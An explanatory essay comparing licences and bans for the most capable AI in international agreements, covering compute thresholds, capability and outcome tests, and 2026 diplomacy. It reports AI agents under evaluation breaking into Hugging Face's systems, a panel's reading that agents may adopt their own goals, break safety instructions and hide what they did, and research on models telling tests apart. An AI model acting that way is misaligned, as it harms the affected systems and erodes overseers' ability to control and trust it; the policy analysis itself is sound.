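# Licensing or Banning the Most Capable AI in an International Agreement

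## The choice and where governments stand

International control of advanced AI means rules, agreed between states, about who may build the most capable AI systems and on what terms. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published a number of plans for it, many of which sort AI into tiers by how dangerous each class of system could be. There is little disagreement about the lower tiers. Hardly anyone wants to put rules on a program that only plays chess, and few planners object to registration or a safety audit for something stronger. They disagree about the top tier, the most capable class that a plan defines. Some would let a named developer build such systems under strict conditions, and others would ban everyone from building them.

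The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, has published proposals for both licensing and a ban. Its 2023 framework allowed developers to build AI in the top tier if they could satisfy an international agency. In 2025 the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, published his own plan, *Keep the Future Human*. The tier table in its *Appendixes* keeps the 2023 threshold of 10^27 FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer) but bans AI in that tier.

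| | 2023 framework, top row | 2025 plan, top row |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10^27 FLOP in training | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second in running |
| Capability | Potential to enable artificial general intelligence (AGI), alone or with other techniques | No separate test; the row below covers AGI |
| To train | The international agency approves the safety plan in advance | "Prohibited pending international agreed lift of compute cap" |
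| To deploy | The agency certifies a proof that the model meets its specifications | The same prohibition |

Under the plan in the 2023 row, a single developer can seek approval on its own. It writes a safety plan, trains the model if the agency approves, and then submits a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the model meets specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, a kill-switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and robustness to malicious use. Under the plan in the 2025 row, developers cannot apply for approval. The agency and the states that signed the agreement set a cap on computing power, which binds every developer in those states until the agency raises it.

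In his 2025 plan, Aguirre applies the old list of specifications one tier down, to AGI that stays under the cap. National authorities approve these systems, and a safety case (a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that risk stays below a set level) replaces the proof. He thinks the agency might raise the cap if safety can be proved, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees".

The two rows therefore differ less than the word "prohibited" suggests. A licence that requires proof of "alignment with human values" keeps the tier empty as long as nobody can state that requirement in a form a proof could check, and nobody has yet. The main difference is who can open the tier. Under the 2023 row, a developer with a successful proof would have opened it for itself alone. Under the 2025 row, governments have to agree first, and any of them may hold out for reasons unrelated to safety.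 Once they agree, the higher limit applies to everyone.

The 2025 row is ambiguous because it covers any model that "also exceeds" the limits, which could mean either AGI above the cap or any model above the cap. Aguirre's example of how a shutdown would begin suggests the second reading, since the US government there asks companies to stop every training run above 10^27 FLOP, whatever the model can do.

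### Tiers, compute and the words for very capable AI

Planners use tiers because a rule strict enough for the most dangerous systems would be too restrictive for the rest. Ideally the tiers would depend only on capability, but a developer can't learn what a model can do until it exists. A regulator deciding whether a training run may start needs a measure that is available beforehand, such as training compute, the total number of operations that go into making a model. The developer has to buy or rent the chips and can estimate the total in advance.

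In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most rely on a compute threshold. More training compute tends to bring more capability, and governments can monitor the concentrated supply chain for chips. The link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern, so the threshold works best as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

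Drafters also have to decide what counts towards the total. Keep the Future Human uses a broad definition that includes data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) as well as the main run. If a small model learned from the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, the larger model's training counts too. Failed trials that a human discarded do not count. Under a narrower definition, a developer could split one large run into several that each seem harmless.

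Computing capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Aguirre's limit on running a model, 10^20 FLOP per second, therefore corresponds to 100,000 such chips. A cluster of that size, working at full speed, would reach his training limit of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs operate well below theoretical speed, and at 40 per cent efficiency it would take about 290 days. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of Aguirre's training limit.

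Two terms for capability recur in the plans. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human experts across most cognitive work, though each author makes the definition stricter or looser. In its 2023 table, the Future of Life Institute required expert-level performance at every economically valuable cognitive task. Aguirre requires three traits together: strong autonomy (carrying out many-step tasks without much supervision), strong generality, and strong intelligence, meaning expert-level results. He judges that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had only generality, and that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A ban on AGI would also cover superintelligence, but a ban on superintelligence could leave AGI lawful, so a treaty has to define whichever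 term it uses. This has become more pressing because President Trump wants to replace the name "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" altogether, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

### Four ways to treat the top tier

Under a licence, an authority gives a named developer advance permission to train or run a top-tier system, sets conditions, and can withdraw the permission. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend comes close to a licensing system. Developers above a compute threshold would submit to audits of their models, information security and internal governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

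A conditional prohibition bans the top tier for everyone and ends only when stated conditions are met. Aguirre's top row is an example, though it sets only one condition, an agreement to lift the cap, and mentions provable safety as a possible standard for that agreement. A permanent prohibition states no condition for ending it. "Permanent" describes only the treaty's text, since the states that wrote it can always amend it or withdraw.

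An exclusive international project is a single jointly governed body that may build AI the agreement forbids everyone else to build. The researcher Tolga Bilge has proposed one called the Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only the laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and even the laboratory could not develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold 250 times higher. One treaty can therefore apply different rules above different compute thresholds.

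Authors in the field do not always distinguish permanent bans from conditional ones. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues describe Bilge's upper limit as an unconditional prohibition, and in the same sentence they group it with a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others to forbid "unacceptable risk" systems until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. The second ban could be lifted once those mechanisms exist, but Bilge's, as they describe it, has no condition for ending. This is a large difference for a government deciding whether to sign, because a state that expects the science of AI safety to advance may accept a pause of uncertain length but refuse a permanent ban.

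An advocate can call for both licensing and a ban. In September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country for a licensing regime that would require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before development and again before release. He also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

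### Governments in December 2026

No treaty in force licenses or bans the most capable AI. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Some legislators have introduced national bills to ban superintelligence. In the autumn of 2026, states made a series of international declarations, most of which stem from one incident.

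That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, examined the case and published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel gave two interpretations. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. The panel concluded that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", but declined to predict a severe loss of control.

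The more worrying reading counts more against a licence than against a ban, because a licensed system runs behind safeguards, and the panel doubts that safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. But the practices it reviewed from other high-risk sectors, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, are common tools of licensing. The panel's press release endorses neither licensing nor a ban.

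On the same day, a group of leaders headed by those of Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The list at launch has 22 signatures from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. Aguirre counted 22 countries, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026) counted 21. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not specify the thresholds or what the states would do once convened. Neither the United States nor China signed.

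President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. Xinhua also reported his assurance that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. He objected specifically to international control, and a week later he signed a "morally binding" set of commitments by the largest AI companies, which *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) calls state-endorsed self-regulation.

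The heads of some of those companies had meanwhile asked the UN for more than their president would accept. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman made modest requests for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. He and Amodei both promised to slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that each company had released new models in the week since its call to "pace the frontier".

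The US government has been more willing to deal directly with China. After a three-day summit that ended in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to the Associated Press (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). An incident channel falls far short of a limit on training, but it suggests that this administration is more likely to accept an agreement between two states than one negotiated at the UN.

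The most detailed text so far is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed on 9 November by the leaders of nine states, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and by nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. These are most of the elements of a licence, but the declaration does not give any authority the power to refuse permission for a training run. The United States and China are again absent, as are Google and Meta.

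Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham put human control of AI at the centre of its plans. The proposed Manchester Compact, described in EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The government will seek this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One advantage of the G20 over the Paris and New York groupings is that it includes both the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) treats their support as a condition of success.

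### The case for neither

Some experts would not give the most capable AI any special status. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Financial Times in 2023 that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive. He considered debate about existential risk premature until someone had a design for a system that could rival even a cat at learning. He also suspected that large companies wanted rules to shut out smaller competitors. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who rate the technology much more highly, accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI is transformative and improving fast, and that it may come to automate AI research. They doubt that this must end in superintelligence, and they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the models do, which leaves time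 to adapt. Their priority is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and repair harm from any source. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limits on who may build powerful AI are hard to enforce once the knowledge has spread, and that they concentrate capability in a few places whose failure would then hurt everyone.

The Hugging Face breach counts against LeCun's argument about timing, since agents far short of superintelligence did real damage. It fits the case for resilience better. On the panel's simpler reading, better ordinary security was what was missing, and a rule limited to the most capable systems might not have covered the agents involved. Advocates of licences and bans are worried about a different event, in which people cannot stop a system or repair the damage it does. Resilience offers little protection against that,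 so the disagreement is largely about how likely such a system is and how soon it could arrive.

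## Deciding where the top tier begins

Anyone who wants special rules for the most capable AI has to say which systems the rules cover. A ban with a threshold far above anything companies plan to train changes nothing for years, and a licence with a low enough threshold can delay more work than such a ban. Published plans set very different thresholds. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would forbid every new training run above 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence built with present methods a threat to human survival. ControlAI, a campaign group with similar fears, would let companies go further with permission, and its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a training licence that begins at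 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre's ban begins at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* adds a duty to report on any model above 10^25 FLOP.

| Plan | Main line | Above the line | Below the line | A new training run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Authorities approve and monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP | Forbidden |
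| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Training licence | No training licence, but bans on certain capabilities still apply | Lawful with a licence, unless the result surpasses human intelligence |
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in running | Ban | Registration from 10^25 FLOP; national approval for AGI | Lawful once registered; AGI also needs an approved safety plan |

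Existing models fall on different sides of these thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that two 2025 models, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft would ban training similar models, while neither model would need ControlAI's training licence. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the total includes the training that follows the main run. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Even so, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have affected most of the Claude models released that year.

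The gap between 10^24 and 10^27 comes from two different aims. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 was higher than the training total of any system that existed when he wrote, so his ban would not have covered any existing system. MIRI's team deliberately set its limit of 10^24 below the frontier. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, that a limit set too high could be catastrophic, and that methods will improve before any treaty takes effect.

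### Drawing the line by compute

A regulator can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 operations, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over MIRI's threshold and under ControlAI's. Afterwards, an inspector can check the developer's figure against the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. A prosecutor would have to prove only how much compute was used, not what the model can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the ability to estimate compute before training and verify it afterwards among the main attractions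 of a compute threshold.

The argument in court would be about what counts toward the total. According to the same article, there is no agreed standard, and most published estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed, treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the fine-tuning alone took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The same model could therefore exceed a threshold under the EU's rules and fall below an identical one under the California bill's. A treaty needs its own counting rules, probably in a technical annex. Aguirre wants a national standards body to write them first and the international standards organisations to follow.

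A precise compute threshold can still be a poor measure of danger. Keep the Future Human concedes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A model's predictions improve smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Drafters therefore can't know in advance where to set a threshold just below the first dangerous model.

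Like Scholefield and colleagues, the Institute for Law & AI therefore treats compute only as a first filter in its article. That suits licensing, because an official examines each model above the threshold and can approve the harmless ones. A ban at a compute threshold has no such review, so any error in setting the threshold goes uncorrected. MIRI accepts this in its draft, which forbids many harmless systems to be sure of stopping a dangerous one.

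### Drawing it by tested capability

A capability line would apply to systems that can do specified things, such as copying themselves to other computers without help. This is closer to what people fear, but before training a regulator would have only forecasts. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic can use a model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting text, to predict the model's general strength after pretraining. That prediction does not show whether the model will have a particular skill. A treaty could require tests at intervals during training, which would at least limit how far a run went past the line before someone stopped it.

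A supervised test can prove that a model is able to copy itself to another machine, but if the model fails, the result shows only that the testers did not get it to happen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects capability tests as the trigger for a pause for a related reason: they look only for dangers somebody has already thought of.

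Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), a research note from the evaluation nonprofit METR, used AI agents to investigate 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. This makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, though it doesn't show that any model hid one. Under a capability line, developers would also have a strong reason to want low scores.

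One capability-style threshold is already in use, and informed people disagree about whether a company has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI's own work plausibly explains the difference. The company said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on the same policy and a report by a METR team with deep access to the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that investigation. If a treaty ban had begun at this threshold, the dispute would have been over whether Anthropic had violated it.

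### Drawing it by outcome

An outcome line specifies a result to avoid but not how to avoid it. One example is ControlAI's rule that AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Some campaigners define the forbidden class even more broadly, as any AI that could lead to human extinction.

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a lawyer who works on AI safety argues that a ban defined by outcome takes effect too late. If the offence is causing extinction, no court would be left to try it. Laws on other serious hazards impose liability before the harm occurs. A company can be fined under European data protection law for poor security even if no one has broken in, and a firm that exports restricted software from the United States without a licence commits an offence whatever it intended. The lawyer wants an AI ban to work in the same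 way, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for precursors to the harm, and gives autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as examples.

The counterargument is that law often works with vague terms. Courts separate murder from manslaughter without a formula, and the LessWrong writer TsviBT asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* (2024) whether the difficulty of defining AGI is really fatal to a ban. The lawyer's answer is that society survives a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive a wrong ruling on AI. Companies are also skilled at staying just inside a rule. Multinationals avoid most of the tax that a law was meant to collect from them, and can show with audited books that they broke no rules. An AI ban that developers avoided to the same degree would have failed.

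I think the objection is decisive against "AI that could cause extinction" as an operative clause.

This objection is weaker against ControlAI's wording, because a system could surpass human intelligence for some time before it harmed anyone. But it is hard to prove that a system has surpassed human intelligence. A developer will point to tasks at which its model still fails, and the regulator will have no agreed list of tasks for settling the question.

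The lawyer's precedents support a compute threshold more than the essay acknowledges. The lawyer argues that nuclear agreements work with concrete quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and the nearest equivalent in AI is counting chips or operations, but there is no comparable unit for systematic deception. Yet the lawyer also warns that policymakers left to themselves will choose compute caps, and that company lawyers will then find ways around them. A measurable limit is the easiest kind to enforce, but it is also the easiest for companies to stay just below, so both points can be true.

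An outcome clause is still useful alongside a measurable threshold because it states the threshold's purpose, which gives an authority grounds to change the threshold. In ControlAI's scheme, the clause also covers models below the compute threshold, and a regulator who finds a breach can withdraw licences, delete the system and seek criminal charges. MIRI's draft similarly aims to prevent superintelligence and uses 10^24 FLOP as the threshold that inspectors check.

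### How a fixed line weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is the original amount divided by r^t. If r is 3, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^27 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, in three years. A developer who stays within a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP could by then build a model that would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP today.

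The rate is uncertain. Research cited in the Institute for Law & AI's article found that improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

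| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | What took 10^27 FLOP takes, after three years | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small models and public methods | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 |
| 2.5-fold | A doubling every nine months | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | Working assumption | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 |

The lowest rate probably understates progress at the frontier, because Patel and Han could use only public methods and many improvements help only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, a cap at 10^24 FLOP would weaken more slowly than one at 10^27, because developers under the lower cap could not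 use the improvements that depend on scale. This supports MIRI's number, though MIRI does not make the argument in its draft.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress in pretraining has sped up. In November, Pachocki (2026) published results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* showing how well OpenAI's base models predict unseen text, a measure he hopes developers will adopt as a shared standard. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

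Loss falls when a developer uses more compute and also when it uses compute better, but only the second weakens a cap, so it would be a mistake to multiply the threefold rate by seven. In *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it tested on little text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching break.

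Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable planning figure, though it is more likely to be too low than too high. If the gw reading is right and two years of improvements can arrive in one model, a cap may look sound at one annual review and be badly out of date by the next.

Most planners expect to move the threshold. The agency Aguirre proposes could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. MIRI's draft gives the decision to a small council, at first only the United States and China, so that few governments have to agree. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a regular expert panel lower the threshold when a model matches the previous best on a broad set of benchmarks with less compute. Benchmarks can serve this purpose even if they miss some dangers, because they only need to track efficiency.

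A drawback of lowering the line is that smaller clusters come under the rules. MIRI's draft already forbids more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities. According to Keep the Future Human, faster hardware could eventually let single processors reach a compute limit.

### What a cap on training leaves out

Pretraining at OpenAI changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Don't Worry About the Vase infers that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.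 A cap that counts only pretraining would treat the two models as near equals.

Counting all training closes that gap but leaves out reasoning at run time. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and its owner can get better answers by using more computation after training, without changing the training total. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

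Aguirre's second limit, 10^20 FLOP per second, is meant to address this problem. It restricts how fast a system can run, though a system under the limit can still spend longer on a task. Raw speed is also an imperfect measure of useful output. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that performance in running models can improve much more than FLOP per second suggests. The useful output possible under a fixed speed cap can therefore also grow over time.

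Fine-tuning creates a loophole if a compute threshold counts only new training. A developer could take a published model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, add 9 × 10^23 of its own, and stay under a threshold of 10^24. Counting the original model's training compute as well would close the loophole. ControlAI also wants a separate licence for applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the changes bring no significant gain in capability. Somebody would have to test for that gain, so the compute rule would still depend on a capability test.

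Distillation is harder to police, because an inspector applying Aguirre's counting rule must know which larger model produced the smaller one's training data. The rule counts every earlier computation that contributed to the data, back to the point where a person significantly changed it. If a dataset includes unedited AI text from the public web, a literal reading could add the training computation of every model that wrote some of that text. A workable treaty would probably need to exclude such text when it makes up less than a set share of the data.

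### A high ban above a low licence

Aguirre suggests that definitions of prohibited AI should be as crisp as possible, while regulators can manage grey areas in what remains lawful. That points to basing a ban on a compute cap, which an inspector can check without judging the model. Licensing can begin at a much lower compute threshold, with regulators using capability tests to decide what each developer must do.

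All three plans in the table combine permission with prohibition. MIRI's draft requires approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which is effectively a licence. ControlAI's plan licenses training from 10^25 FLOP and forbids superintelligence. Under Aguirre's plan, national authorities approve AGI below a cap. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be a crime under MIRI's draft, require a licence under ControlAI's plan and, if the system falls short of AGI, require registration under Aguirre's.

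Supporters of these plans may argue about licences and bans when they actually disagree about how dangerous a 10^26 FLOP model is. A negotiator can check this by asking each side how it would treat training runs of several sizes. If both would license a run of 10^23 FLOP and forbid one of 10^29, they disagree about where to set the threshold and can bargain over it. If one side would license any system with a good enough safety case and the other would refuse them all, no threshold will satisfy both.

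If a treaty has two thresholds, they have to move together. With a licence fixed at 10^25 FLOP and a ban at 10^27, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability would take it from the edge of the ban to the bottom of the licensed range in 4.2 years. After that, a developer could build it without a licence.

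## Writing a licence for the top tier

Once drafters have settled where licensing begins, they have to decide what a developer must do to get a licence and how it can lose one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), an early case for licensing the most capable AI, points to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as models. In these industries, anyone who wants to start a dangerous activity needs the government's permission first, and afterwards has to report regularly and follow safety rules.

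The best argument for a licence over a ban is that a licence gives developers a reason to obey the law. A company that can train its next model legally has a business to lose if it breaks the rules, so it will usually accept inspections. Inspectors also learn how the technology is developing, which Anderljung and colleagues expect to help governments update their rules faster. The public keeps the benefits of any system that is approved. A licensing authority can also tighten the rules gradually, perhaps by adding a round of tests or reducing the permitted size of training runs, while governments with a ban can only keep it or lift it.

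Licensing had prominent supporters early on. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI favoured licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, testified that "we need a licensing regime". *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed scheme for approving frontier AI, quotes both, along with a bipartisan Senate framework that would have let a regulator audit companies seeking licences.

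Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious than the witnesses. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. In 2023 they feared that licensing would burden developers more than the danger of existing models warranted, and that writing rules too early might make mistakes hard to correct. Their argument supports licensing the top tier much better than it supports licensing AI in general.

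### Who has to apply

Besides its training licence for developers, ControlAI would require a compute licence for any cloud provider or data centre with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second, or 100 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would take more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the training licence, so the compute licence would cover many facilities that could not train a top-tier model on their own. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. ControlAI would also require a third licence for applications built on a licensed model, and in the American version of the plan, applicants would have to declare the application's purpose and economic sector.

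Robert Trager and others had proposed something similar in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the scheme, firms would need a licence to train above a compute threshold, and compute providers could refuse to serve firms without one. This would make the rule harder to evade, because a developer that ignored the regulator would still have to find a provider willing to rent it chips.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating the company more than the model. The rules would apply to a company when, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount, and regulators would look mainly at its procedures. A spending test avoids some of the problems with compute thresholds, since a company with a huge research budget stays covered even if better algorithms let it train models with less compute. The test works less well for a government laboratory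 with no published accounts. A drafter can require both a company licence covering security and management and a separate permission for each large training run.

Government laboratories need a separate clause. Without one, a state could stop its companies at the threshold while its armed forces kept developing models above it. Scholefield and colleagues want their Conditional AI Safety Treaty to cover public and private developers, and military and civilian models. They also would not exempt an international research institute, though several other planners would.

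The plans also differ on who grants the licence. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 framework would have an international agency decide on each top-tier system. Trager and others would have an international organisation certify states, which would then license their own companies. A certified state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Certification is probably easier for the leading states to accept, because foreign officials would not need to see how their companies train models. But every other state would have to trust a regulator in Washington or Beijing to be strict with its own country's leading companies.

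### Before and during training

| | Future of Life Institute, top tier | ControlAI | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for training | International agency approves a safety plan | Regulator approves a plan for reducing risk, with shutdown procedures | Audits of the developer's security and governance |
| Checks during training | None listed | Regulator monitors development through the licence | Safety institutes test the model at intervals they approve |
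| Conditions for release | Agency certifies a formal proof | Separate licence for each application | Institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable |
| Power to stop the work | Agency can refuse approval | AI Safety Board can order a shutdown | Institutes decide and governments enforce |
| Penalties | None listed | Loss of licence, deletion of the system, prosecution | Left to each state |

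Before training starts there is no model to test, so a regulator can judge only the developer and its plans. Anderljung and colleagues suggest the regulator ask for protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment for the planned run. They cite two precedents for controlling work at this stage. An experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, vet their staff and accept inspections.

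Licensing only the release of a model would be simpler and closer to how governments approve drugs. But someone could steal a model before release, and a developer could use it heavily inside the company without ever releasing it. A release licence would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were still under evaluation.

During training, inspectors can examine copies of the unfinished model. In AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, the developer trains larger models step by step, submits these copies to outside evaluators and logs them with the national regulator. If the evaluators find dangerous behaviour, the developer stops, reports it, and funds research to understand it. Scholefield and colleagues would have public institutes do the most sensitive tests, with access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit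 security and management, where the methods are better established.

A regulator could also grant permission in small amounts. *Keep the Future Human* describes a metered licence, under which chips perform a fixed amount of training or running and then need fresh permission to continue. The model stops unless the regulator renews permission, so a regulator with doubts does not have to force a shutdown. This depends on chips that can enforce the limit.

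### Release, stopping and penalties

For systems from 10^26 FLOP, one tier below its top, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to submit an assessment that puts an upper bound on the risk of major harm, instead of a proof. National authorities approve the assessment if the bound is below the level they have authorised. The developer needs approval from every country where people can use the model. A country's refusal keeps the model out of its market but does not stop the developer from using it at home.

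ControlAI proposes automatic approval for minor applications, which would reduce the regulator's paperwork. But a mistake in the original licence would then affect every product built on the model, so a drafter who adopts the proposal should let the regulator suspend all the dependent licences together.

The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit where two of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty's three authors work, says the treaty is designed to reduce the risk of losing control of AI and leaves mass unemployment, extreme inequality and the gradual loss of human influence for later work. A country worried about those problems would need further rules for models licensed under the treaty.

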